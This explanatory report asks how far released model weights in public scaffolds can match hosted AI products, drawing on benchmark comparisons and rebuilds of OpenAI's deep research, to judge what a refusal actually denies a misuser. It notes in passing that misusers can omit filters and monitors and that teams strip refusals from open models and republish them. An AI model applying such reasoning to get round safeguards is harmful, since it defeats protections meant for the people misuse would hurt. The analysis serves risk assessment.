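# How far released AI model weights can reproduce the abilities of hosted AI products

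## What a hosted AI product adds to a model

A large language model consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until a computer running them can continue a text sensibly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access to them through hosted products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. OpenAI also released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can open a closed model later but cannot recall copies that people already hold.

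People who download a model's weights get less than a ChatGPT subscriber uses. A hosted product surrounds its model with search, a place to run code, memory, safeguards and a good deal of ordinary software. The system layer is everything in the product except the weights. How far open weights can replace the product, including for people the provider turns away, depends on how much of the product's ability comes from this layer and how easily outsiders can rebuild it.

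### One request, with and without the product

A user might give a hosted product the names of three court rulings on tenants' deposits and ask it to compare them and note whether later courts still follow them.

Before a user's question reaches the model, software builds a prompt around it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists the prompt's contents for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: a system message, definitions of the available tools, standing instructions and a description of the working environment, followed by the user's words. General-purpose products build prompts in a similar way, though the details differ. The software converts the prompt into tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the model produces more tokens in response.

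Those tokens form either a final message or a tool call. Here the model will probably output a tool call, a short structured text that names the search tool and a query. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." A separate program, on the provider's server or the user's machine, reads the call, performs the search and appends the results to the prompt. It then runs the model again on the whole lengthened prompt. The next outputs may be calls to open the first judgment and then the second, and later ones may be calls to search for cases that cite all three. This cycle is called the agent loop. The software that runs it is the scaffold, which many developers call a harness.

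Judgments are long, and the prompt grows with every step. Each model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one pass, so the scaffold has to shorten the prompt to fit. Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items that represents it. Anthropic's Agent SDK lets other programmers use the loop from its coding product Claude Code, and the company warns that specific early instructions may be lost in such a summary. If the user had asked at the start for appellate rulings only, a poor summary could lose that condition halfway through. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call. The user sees one question and one answer, though the model may have run dozens of times.

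OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the larger gpt-oss model as a 60.8 GiB download that fits on a single 80 GB graphics processor. To run it, the owner must install inference software, available for free, which loads the weights and computes tokens from them. The owner can then type the same question, but the weights alone don't include a search tool, and the model's knowledge stops in June 2024. It may describe a famous ruling correctly, invent a plausible holding for an obscure one, and miss an appeal from last spring.

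The hosted product's advantage on this task was that it could find and check the material. If the owner finds the three judgments and pastes them in, most of the difficulty is gone, because the model needs only its weights and enough computer memory to read them, compare their reasoning and write up the result.

A model run on its own may also output tool calls that no program is there to carry out. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) reports public test logs in which gpt-oss-120b called a file-editing tool 860 times although nobody had defined one. The calls were a trained habit rather than hallucination, as the tool existed in OpenAI's own coding software. Mavrin worked out which other tools the model tended to call unprompted, then defined them. On prompts that invited the model to explore a code repository, calls to the directory-listing tool rose from 29% to 99%. With those tools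 and the model's native message format, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software, compared with OpenAI's published 60.7%. Mavrin added only software, so the released weights already had this ability.

### The parts of the system layer

Anthropic's late-2026 comparison of Claude subscriptions shows that a single product bundles web search, code execution, memory, connectors to other services, a research mode and a coding agent. Usage limits apply to the whole bundle.

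Search and browsing supply information that is too recent or too obscure to be in the weights. A search tool returns web addresses and extracts, and a fetch tool retrieves a full page. Some products also operate a browser, clicking and typing as a person would. Code execution lets the model run programs in a sandbox, an isolated machine that returns their output to the model. In the example, a short program could sort two hundred later citations by date and court, which text generation alone does unreliably.

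The reasoning budget is the amount of text a model may write for itself before it answers. Anthropic's *Effort* documents a setting that controls how many tokens Claude uses, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss to work at three levels of reasoning effort. Changing the level alone can have a large effect. On the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition, gpt-oss-120b without tools scored 50.4% at the low level, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high.

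Hosted AI products usually add memory without changing the model's weights. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes one such design, in which the agent writes notes to a directory of files that persist between sessions and reads them back when a task requires them.

The scaffold connects these parts. It runs the loop and trims the context, and it may also supply prewritten guidance for particular jobs, call other models, sample several answers and pick one by vote, or prompt the model to criticise its own draft. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared scaffolds using a public leaderboard of agent tests and found that the choice of scaffold could in some cases change the cost of reaching a given score by a factor of 100.

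Connected accounts extend what an agent can access. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI (2026) introduced in July, works across a user's linked apps and files, runs tasks on a schedule and lets the user approve important actions. An agent's access to a mailbox depends more on the user's permission than on the model's skill.

Unlike the other things a hosted product adds to a model, safeguards exist to withhold ability. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) includes among them training that teaches a model to refuse, filters that screen both requests and replies, and monitors that check the model's reasoning before the user sees an answer. Refusal training is part of the weights, so it is included in a download, while the filters and monitors remain on the provider's servers. OpenAI told businesses building on gpt-oss that they might need to add their own protections to replicate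 those in its products. Someone who wants to misuse the model has no reason to add them, because safeguards are the one part of the system layer that person loses nothing by leaving out.

### Software, services, computing and habits

Some of these parts are software that someone trying to rebuild a hosted product around downloaded weights can copy. Others are services they must rent, computing they must pay for, or habits trained into the weights.

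The software around the model is the easiest part to reproduce. Anthropic's documentation describes the agent loop as a single "while" statement that runs the model's tool calls and continues until the model stops making them. More complete scaffolds are public too. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. Their designs varied widely, with anywhere from no tools to 37 and seven ways of shortening the context, but every agent that let the model act for itself could read, search, edit and run code. Codex itself is open source, and users can connect it to any server that follows OpenAI's interface. Copying a scaffold takes some skill the first time, but whoever gets one working can publish it, and others then need very little skill to copy it.

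Nobody downloads a search index that covers the live web, so an agent has to query one that someone else runs. Such services are cheap. Anthropic's price list from early 2026 set a price of $10 per thousand searches, and five cents an hour for a code container beyond a free allowance. For misuse, it matters more that the owner of a hosted service can keep records and close accounts. Public software sometimes depends on a hosted service in a way that is easy to miss. The Codex scaffold is open, but to shorten a long conversation it now calls an OpenAI server, which returns part of the result in encrypted form. Someone copying the product would have to use a plain written summary instead, as an early version of Codex did.

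Computing power isn't secret, and anyone a seller will serve can buy it, but larger tasks cost more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's price as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. People who run open-weight models pay for hardware instead, and they need more of it than the download size suggests. Mavrin notes that 16 GB of memory is enough to load gpt-oss-20b but not to run it as a coding agent, because long contexts need additional memory. Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models, because these models require so much computing power and expertise.

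Trained habits belong to the weights rather than the system layer, but the tools are of little use without them. Anthropic publishes standard formats for several tools and recommends them over home-made equivalents because it has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with those exact formats. OpenAI likewise trained gpt-oss to browse and run Python, and released only basic reference harnesses with the weights. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), reports that developers increasingly train planning, tool use, checking and error recovery into the model itself. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets its developer's agent training too, but a closed model's habits stay on the server, so even a perfect copy of its scaffold does not reproduce them.

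Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code while adjusting Claude Code to suit Claude. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that this may give the pair an advantage outsiders cannot easily replicate. They present the idea as speculation because they cannot tell from their data whether it has happened.

Most parts of a product combine several of the four.

| Part | Software to copy | Service to rent | Computing to pay for | Habit in the weights |
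|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and browsing | Page-fetching and browser code | Search index | Tokens spent reading pages | Good queries, choice of links |
| Code execution | Sandbox | Hosted container (optional) | A machine to run it | Writing and correcting programs |
| Reasoning budget | A setting | None | Nearly all of it | Productive use of long reasoning |
| Memory | File storage | None | Tokens spent rereading notes | Choice of what to record |
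| Scaffold | Nearly all of it | Occasional server functions | Retries and extra passes | Familiarity with tool formats |
| Connected accounts | Connectors | The accounts themselves | Little | Care with irreversible actions |
| Safeguards | Filters and monitors | None | Extra checks on each request | Refusals |

### What a refusal denies

When a hosted product refuses a request, the person who made it does not lose everything the product could have done. The loss is a difference:

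ability denied = ability with the hosted product − ability with the best substitute

Someone refused by a hosted AI product might turn to a rival product with weaker safeguards, open weights in a public scaffold, or a library and a patient colleague. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try several others. A refusal denies a determined misuser little if free software and open weights together match the hosted product, and more if the system layer is hard to copy or the model's habits exist only in closed weights.

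The four kinds of part contribute differently to the gap between a hosted product and released weights. Copyable software adds almost nothing. A rented service adds to the gap only to the extent that its owner refuses customers. Computing excludes people who can't afford it, though more people can each year as its price falls. Behaviors found only in closed models add to the gap until an open-weight model acquires them, and nobody knows in advance when that will happen.

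Tse and colleagues apply the same reasoning in the other direction, to the decision to publish weights. Under what they call the marginal-risk approach, an open model adds minimal risk if it only offers abilities that are already cheap and accessible. They acknowledge that each release can look harmless compared with the one before, while the small increases in risk add up.

How determined users are also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open model's safeguards, and identifies highly motivated actors as the concern. But Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team can remove a model's refusals and republish it, so that ordinary users only need to download it. Public scaffolds can be shared in the same way.

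The subtraction also omits a misuser's risk of being noticed, because it counts only ability. A person who tries one hosted product after another gives each provider a chance to notice, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with their copies. A refusal that denies a misuser almost no ability may still force them to leave a trail or spend time.

### Which abilities count

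Not every ability in that difference matters for misuse. Skill at comparing court rulings is irrelevant to most attacks, as is much of what subscribers pay for in a hosted product. Tse and colleagues define "enabling capabilities" as the core abilities that make a specific risk scenario possible when a model runs without additional safeguards. Among these, they single out bottleneck capabilities, whose presence or absence most directly determines whether the harm can occur. On this basis, misuse-relevant capability is the ability of a model and its surrounding software, without safeguards, to carry out the steps that determine whether a particular harmful act succeeds.

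The words "without safeguards" separate what a model can do from what it is allowed to do. Tse and colleagues would assess a closed model as its provider deploys it, including refusals and monitoring, and an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced actor could extract through further training. That approach is sensible for deciding on a release, but it would mislead as a comparison of ability because the closed model's result would also reflect its safeguards. For example, the nonprofit SaferAI could not finish a cybersecurity benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

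General benchmarks are a loose proxy for misuse-relevant capability because they average over many tasks, while a single step can block an operation. A model that completes nine stages of a ten-stage operation but always fails the tenth would have an excellent average score, yet the operation would fail. A weaker model that is good at the tenth stage might provide exactly what a skilled person lacked. Question-and-answer tests are also a poor measure of performance on long tasks with tools. Guo and colleagues observe that leading models scored near the maximum on many such tests while still failing often at multi-step work.

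Even a test of multi-step work scores a model together with its scaffold, the software around it. Gundlach and colleagues found that changing the scaffold substantially reordered the models on most of the benchmarks they examined. An open-weight model that trails a closed one by ten points may therefore be weaker, or it may be equally capable but running in a scaffold that does not suit it. The score alone is not enough to tell which.

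## Controlled comparisons that separate the scaffold from the model

Researchers run several models in several scaffolds on the same tasks to tell whether poor performance comes from a weak model or an unsuitable scaffold. The results need some care to interpret because a scaffold can help one model more than another.

### Dividing the gap

Let S(m, h) be the score of model m in scaffold h. In the simplest case the model is closed or open, and the scaffold is a provider's hosted one or a public one, which makes four scores. The total gap between the hosted product and a downloaded model in free software is

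S(closed, hosted) − S(open, public)

Four invented scores illustrate how to divide it:

| | Hosted scaffold | Public scaffold | Value of the hosted scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 70 | 62 | 8 |
| Open model | 55 | 50 | 5 |
| Value of the closed weights | 15 | 12 | |

The total gap is 20 points. Starting from the full product, an analyst could replace the scaffold first, which lowers the score from 70 to 62, and then the weights, which lowers it to 50. The scaffold then accounts for 8 points and the weights for 12. Replacing the weights first gives a different answer: 15 points for the weights (70 to 55) and 5 for the scaffold (55 to 50). Both calculations are correct. They disagree because the hosted scaffold is worth more to the closed model than to the open one, and the size of the disagreement is the interaction:

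interaction = [S(closed, hosted) − S(closed, public)] − [S(open, hosted) − S(open, public)] = 8 − 5 = 3

The 20 points are therefore 5 + 12 + 3. Someone who already runs the open model in public software would gain 5 points from a copy of the hosted scaffold, or 12 from a copy of the closed weights. The last 3 points, the interaction, require both. An analyst can split them equally, which makes the scaffold worth 6.5 points and the weights 13.5, but no single change would produce either of those gains. If the interaction is zero, the order of subtraction doesn't matter. If it is negative, the scaffold helps the weaker model more than the stronger one, perhaps by supplying checks that the stronger one performs unprompted.

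*MedicalHarness* (2026) applies the same analysis to larger grids of models and scaffolds, and adds a component for the variation between repeated runs of the same pair. Its "harness share" combines the scaffold's average effect with the interaction between scaffold and model. Assigning that interaction to the model instead would give the model a larger share from the same data, so readers need the definition to interpret the percentage.

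S(open, hosted) is the hardest of the four scores to obtain because providers don't normally run a rival's weights inside their own products. Researchers can approximate it with a downloadable version of a provider's scaffold, such as Anthropic's Agent SDK, but this version leaves out anything that runs only on the provider's servers.

### Evidence that the scaffold matters a great deal

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues made an early estimate of the gains from post-training enhancements, techniques that improve a finished model without repeating its main training run. They expressed each gain as the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. According to Gundlach and colleagues, some of the techniques were worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute, and an agent scaffold called LATS was worth about 10-fold. Scaffolds have become much more complex since then, so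 these figures are mainly of historical interest.

For their own estimate, Gundlach and colleagues compared how much of the variation in agent benchmark scores the models and the scaffolds each explained. They used results for 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public index that records accuracy and cost. The leaderboard typically runs each model both in a scaffold made for the benchmark and in a general-purpose one.

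Most of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so a scaffold could look good just because its benchmark is easy. Gundlach and colleagues therefore started with a regression, an equation fitted to the data, that predicted scores from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost. This explained about 52% of the variation (an adjusted R² of 0.519). They then added either a term for each model or a term for each scaffold, and the scaffold terms improved the prediction more. They put the scores on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, because a rise from 94% to 95% often reflects a larger gain in ability than a one-point rise in the middle of the range.

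The 100-fold differences in cost came from moving a model from the general scaffold to a specialist one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so in the strongest cases changing the scaffold lowered cost as much as roughly two years of progress would.

They also found that a scaffold's effect depended heavily on the model and the benchmark. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific programming, one specialist scaffold consistently made models cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, which poses general research questions that require web browsing and reading files, a specialist scaffold improved some models and harmed others. When two models both changed scaffold on GAIA, they kept their relative order only about 58% of the time.

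Gundlach and colleagues call this a first pass. They had data on only a handful of general scaffolds, so most of their comparisons were between a specialist scaffold and one unusual general scaffold, in which the model acts only by writing Python code. They note that many of the scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline that allowed no tool calls. The specialist scaffolds may also be overfitted to their own benchmarks and work less well elsewhere. Claude Opus carried out the data analysis under the researchers' direction.

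The result also depends on the sample. The eighteen frontier models resemble one another more than they resemble a small model on a laptop, so adding weak models would raise the share of variation that models explain. The shares also depend on which sources of variation are counted in the total. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), task difficulty accounted for about 33% of the variation in agent results and differences between benchmarks for about 26%, while the fit between particular models and scaffolds contributed little. Gundlach and colleagues removed benchmark differences before they compared models with scaffolds, so the two findings are compatible.

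A designed experiment avoids some of these problems. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, published the hypotheses and design before collecting data, then ran five closed models in three scaffolds on 53 easier and 86 harder GAIA questions, with three attempts at each. One scaffold was ReAct, the standard loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. In the third, the model wrote a plan without access to tools, then carried it out from a fresh prompt.

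On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% with the planner, actor and rater and 56% with ReAct. This 28-point gap excludes runs that hit a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. The fault mostly affected the two scaffolds with planning, so counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The choice of scaffold made much less difference to GPT-5.5, with a gap of 6 points on the harder questions and 4 on the easier ones.

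Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. With the faulty runs excluded, results on the easier questions fitted this prediction for Anthropic's models. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, the smallest model, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest of the three, was the most sensitive to the choice of scaffold. A statistical test confirmed that scaffold effects differed between models, but Starace rejected the hypothesis because the overall trend was in the wrong direction. A stronger model may need no help with easy tasks but make better use of a good scaffold on hard ones.

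The experiment has a flaw that affects its largest number. Starace left the ReAct scaffold with its original tools, so it had a browser instead of the search tool the other two scaffolds had, and it lacked a text editor. Comparisons with ReAct therefore don't separate the effect of the loop's design from the effect of the tools. The other two scaffolds shared one set of tools, and Opus performed about equally well with either. Starace also switched off extended reasoning in all five models to control costs, and a written plan may help a model more when it can't first reason at length.

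More tool calls did not bring better results. On the harder questions, models averaged 22 tool calls per attempt with ReAct and 6.4 when they planned first. When a tool call failed partway through, models still reached the right answer in 38% of attempts with ReAct, 51% with planning first, and 57% with the planner, actor and rater.

### Evidence that it matters little

In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects on long professional tasks. They worked with investment bankers to write 100 assignments, such as building a valuation spreadsheet or a client presentation, which took people five hours on average. An automated grader marked each result against a rubric of about 150 criteria. The researchers ran two models in three open-source scaffolds, OpenHands, OpenCode and Goose. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 52.9 and 53.2, a spread smaller than the variation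 between repeated runs. GPT-5.2 scored between 54.5 and 56.7. Running time varied more, with GPT-5.2 taking about 16 minutes per task in OpenCode and nearly 30 in OpenHands.

Lau and colleagues did find that scores rose significantly when they added professional conventions and formatting guidance to the prompts. A provider could put such guidance in its scaffold, but so could anyone who knows the profession. The test shows that three public scaffolds are interchangeable for two closed models. It included no provider's own scaffold and no open-weight model, so it doesn't show whether the result holds for either.

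Guo and colleagues collected scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs. The model scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of Python, and 77.6% in the much more elaborate OpenHands. Anthropic reported 80.9% in its own scaffold. That is about three points above the score in the best public scaffold, but some of the gap may reflect different settings, because nobody ran the three under identical conditions.

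The spread on this benchmark used to be wider. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across six scaffolds. This suggests that newer models need less support from the scaffold for this kind of work, but the pattern does not hold on every coding benchmark. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. A narrow spread therefore depends on the tasks and the scaffolds compared as well as on the model.

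The broadest test of an open-weight model comes from its developer, DeepSeek-AI. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports results for one set of weights in eight configurations from six scaffold families, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, keeping the tasks and sampling settings the same. Scores ranged from 65.5% to 74.2% on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, and from 84.1% to 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work.

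| Scaffold | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 74.2 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek Harness, minimal | 72.6 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek Harness, standard | 70.5 | 85.8 |
| Claude Code | 69.8 | 88.0 |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC mode | 67.6 | 85.8 |
| Pi | 66.2 | 86.1 |
| Codex | 65.6 | 84.1 |
| OpenCode | 65.5 | 85.0 |

DeepSeek-AI concludes that the model's abilities transfer well between scaffolds and credits the variety of scaffolds used in training. The model worked in all eight scaffolds and did best in the two simplest. But its scores vary enough between scaffolds to change a comparison with closed models. DeepSeek-AI lists Claude Opus 5 at 74.0% on DeepSWE, so its model appears level with Opus 5 in mini-SWE-agent and more than eight points behind in OpenCode. On Terminal-Bench the spread is only 6.5 points, but the model failed about two fifths fewer tasks in the best scaffold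 than in the worst.

Raising the model's reasoning effort setting from 25 to 100 had an effect of similar size, lifting its DeepSWE score from 66.0% to 74.2%.

### Models in their makers' scaffolds

*AGENCYBENCH* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), unlike the comparisons above, tests open and closed models side by side in a closed developer's scaffold. The benchmark consists of long tasks in areas such as game development, programming and research, which require on average about 90 tool calls and a million tokens. Six models were run on ten scenarios in three scaffolds: the benchmark's own, Anthropic's Agent SDK and OpenAI's equivalent.

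| Model | AgencyBench scaffold | Anthropic's SDK | OpenAI's SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (closed) | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (closed) | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (open) | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax-M2 (open) | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 (open) | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

Claude gained 20.5 points in Anthropic's scaffold, while GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 in OpenAI's. GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2 also did best in Anthropic's scaffold, improving by 10.6 and 8.6 points, but Kimi K2 Thinking lost 5.9 points there.

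The rows for Claude and GLM-4.6 give scores for all four combinations of model and scaffold. Claude in Anthropic's scaffold scores 37.7 points higher than GLM-4.6 in the AgencyBench scaffold. The scaffold accounts for 20.5 points of that gap (54%) if Claude's scaffold is replaced before its weights, but only 10.6 points (28%) if the weights are replaced first. The 9.9-point difference between these estimates is the interaction between model and scaffold.

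The result also depends on which open model is used. In the AgencyBench scaffold, Kimi and Claude scored almost the same. In Anthropic's SDK, MiniMax-M2, the best of the open models there, trailed Claude by 16.9 points. Someone rebuilding the product around open weights can download the SDK too, but would still lack Claude's greater ability to use it.

Ten scenarios are a small sample for these comparisons. In the same AgencyBench scaffold, GLM-4.6 scored 4.4 points higher than Kimi on the full set of 32 scenarios but 16.9 points lower on the ten. If the choice of scenarios can change the gap between two models that much, a difference of a few points between scaffolds may be chance. Claude's 20.5-point difference is harder to attribute to chance, but it needs to be repeated on more tasks.

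Some models score lowest in their own maker's scaffold, according to Terminal-Bench 2.0 results that Guo and colleagues gathered from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.6 scored lowest in Claude Code, at 58.0%, and reached 76.4% in a scaffold called Meta-Harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest in Google's Gemini CLI, at 59.4%, and reached 80.2% in TongAgents. GPT-5, however, did best in OpenAI's Codex. Among the 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds, the median difference between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points.

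These leaderboard entries come from different teams with different prompts and budgets, so they are not a controlled experiment. Some of the gain also required more computing power. Opus 4.6 read a median of 755,000 tokens per attempt in Meta-Harness and 79,000 in Terminus 2, where it scored 62.9%. Guo and colleagues also found large gains from newer models in an unchanged scaffold. In Terminus 2, GPT-5 scored 35.2% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7%.

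### What could reconcile the findings

A comparison between the best and worst scaffold depends heavily on how bad the worst one is. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software-repair agents that often submitted an empty patch because they had saved their changes in the wrong way. Adding one check before submission raised the pass rate by more than 2%, by recovering repairs that the model could already make but the original scaffold lost.

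ReAct may often be the weak scaffold that produces a large gap. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports tests of three closed models in four scaffolds on simulated customer service for a shop. ReAct scored lowest with all three models. The largest difference between scaffolds for a single model was 27 percentage points, but that is only four of the 15 tasks run for each combination. ReAct was also the lowest-scoring scaffold in Starace's largest gap, whereas Lau and colleagues compared three mature scaffolds and found almost no gap.

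A poorly matched scaffold hurts very small models most. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a scaffold built for models that run on a consumer graphics card. A Gemma model with about two billion weights scored 0.821 in Mingbird and 0.271 in the best of three other open scaffolds. In 53 of its 54 runs in the other scaffolds, the model stopped within two minutes, although it had at least ninety. Mingbird runs checks on the files and does not let a job end if they fail. Wang and Huang tested their own product, and their models are far weaker than those in the other studies. Still, the results show how a scaffold can supply persistence that a larger model has from training.

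For estimating misuse, the best scaffold a person can get matters more than the average one. A determined user of open weights can try several public scaffolds and keep the one that works best, so a large spread among them mostly means that tests using only one may understate what that user can do. The relevant comparison is between the best public scaffold and the provider's. On SWE-bench Verified, that difference was about three points for Opus 4.5, and on Terminal-Bench, outsiders' scaffolds scored higher than the model makers' own for some models.

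The scaffold's effect also depends on the type of task, not just its length. The effect was small on the banking tasks, even though they were long. It is large in web navigation because the scaffold determines how a page appears to the model and which actions the model can take. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-4o completed 13.1% of tasks on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, with only a basic baseline scaffold, and 54.6% with the best one. The highest WebArena score they list is 74.3%, by the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2 in a specialised scaffold. Coding tests may depend less on the scaffold because a terminal already presents everything as text and reports errors promptly.

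Joint training of model and scaffold could explain Claude's jump in AgencyBench, and Li and colleagues suggest that GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2 may also have been trained in ways that suit Anthropic's scaffold. The two models' scores are consistent with this but cannot confirm it. Training across many scaffolds, as DeepSeek-AI describes, should make the choice of scaffold matter less.

These benchmarks test office work, software repair, web research and customer service, not misuse. DeepSeek-AI also ran its model on cybersecurity benchmarks but did not include them in its comparison of scaffolds. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which is closer to the subject of misuse, found that the choice of scaffold had a small effect on average across 60,112 results on safety benchmarks, but the effect varied by benchmark. However, the study measured how safely models behaved, not how much they could help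 someone intent on harm.

A two-by-two comparison of models and scaffolds would also be harder to complete for misuse tasks, because refusals would lower the closed model's score in both scaffolds. Researchers would need either a version of the closed model without safeguards or tasks that require the same skills without triggering refusals.

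## OpenAI's deep research and its open copies

Web research was one of the first hosted products that outsiders tried to rebuild in public. On 2 February 2025 OpenAI launched deep research, a mode of ChatGPT that searched the web for 5 to 30 minutes and then wrote a report with citations. Two days later Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, published a free imitation. It scored about 12 points lower than deep research on GAIA, the benchmark of general research questions. The imitation copied only the software, but live search also depends on rented services and on behaviour the model learns in training.

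### How live search works

A crawler downloads web pages and follows their links to find more. An index organises the text so that a search engine can find pages matching a query without rereading all of them. Crawling software is free, but covering the web takes a lot of storage and bandwidth, and websites can block crawlers. Most people who build agents therefore rent both the crawler and the index.

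The search engine then must pick a few results from millions of pages. BM25, an old but still widely used method, scores a page by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. A dense retriever uses a neural network to convert passages and queries into lists of numbers, and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. It can match a query about tenants' deposits to a page that mentions only money held by a landlord. Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that rescores and reorders the best candidates. Outsiders can copy this software or make their own. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) describes how a competitive reranker was trained from scratch on public data, mostly with a handful of graphics processors.

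The page fetcher is simple software too, though some pages work only in a full browser and some sites refuse automated visitors.

The scaffold controls how much text reaches the model, which matters because one question may take dozens of searches. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) describe a scaffold that searches passages of up to 1,024 tokens, selects 300 candidates, reranks them and keeps ten. It then gives the model only the best-matching tenth or so of each passage. The model can request the surrounding text, and the scaffold uses a short reference in place of any snippet it has already supplied. CORE doesn't require retraining the model. Each of three models answered more questions correctly with CORE than with two other open scaffolds on all three benchmarks in the study.

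The model still has to search well, which means turning a vague question into queries, judging which sources to trust, dropping leads that go nowhere and recognising when it has enough evidence. These habits come from training, and they were the main novelty in deep research. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) says that reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks taught the model to plan a search, backtrack and react to what it found. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) identifies the model as an early version of the reasoning model o3, optimised for browsing. According to The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman called the product an "extremely simple agent" consisting of o3 with web browsing and Python.

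### The Hugging Face reproduction

Tools similar to OpenAI's deep research existed before February 2025. According to *Agents Go Deep*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, Google had launched a product of the same name in December 2024, and the open project gpt-researcher had used an agent to run web searches since 2023. But OpenAI's scores were much higher than earlier ones, and the company published little about the software around the model. Hugging Face's engineers gave themselves 24 hours to reproduce the results and release an open version of that software.

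Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) describes an agent that uses a text-only browser and a file reader from Microsoft Research's Magentic-One, with few changes. It runs on Hugging Face's own agent library, smolagents, in which the model acts by writing Python code. The agent scored 55.15% on GAIA's validation set, compared with about 46% for Magentic-One, the previous best open system. OpenAI had reported 67.36% for deep research with a single attempt at each question, and 72.57% when it took the consensus of 64 answers. OpenAI also blocked several websites on which GAIA's answers had leaked. Hugging Face describes no such step, so the comparison may slightly understate OpenAI's lead.

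Only the copy's software was open. A post by the Hugging Face team describes the 55% result as "powered by o1", an OpenAI model that people could pay to use but not download. The team had not tried to reproduce OpenAI's training, and it listed tests with open models such as DeepSeek-R1 as future work.

The 12-point gap therefore combines at least two differences. OpenAI had a newer model specially trained in browsing, and it probably had a better browser. Hugging Face named improving its own browser as its most important next step. Nobody outside OpenAI could run the deep research model in Hugging Face's scaffold to measure the two effects separately.

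When Hugging Face's engineers made the model in their system write its actions in JSON, a standard data format, instead of Python, the score fell from 55% to 33%. This 22-point drop is larger than the gap between Hugging Face's system and OpenAI's, but it may not carry over to other models. The specialist scaffold that had mixed effects in the GAIA comparison by Gundlach and colleagues was a version of Hugging Face's scaffold.

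The copy scored well on the benchmark but was not a finished product. Users of its public demo waited in queues of more than a hundred people and then got errors. In one case, the software sent 419,624 tokens to a model that could accept only 128,000.

### Open-weight models that learned to search

A fully open copy needed weights trained to carry out research. Developers trained open models to do this partly on synthetic data, made up of artificial research questions and records of agents working through them. McConnon reports in *Deep research on a dime* that Alibaba used this method for Tongyi DeepResearch, a research agent with about 30 billion weights, which topped Hugging Face's list of most-downloaded models.

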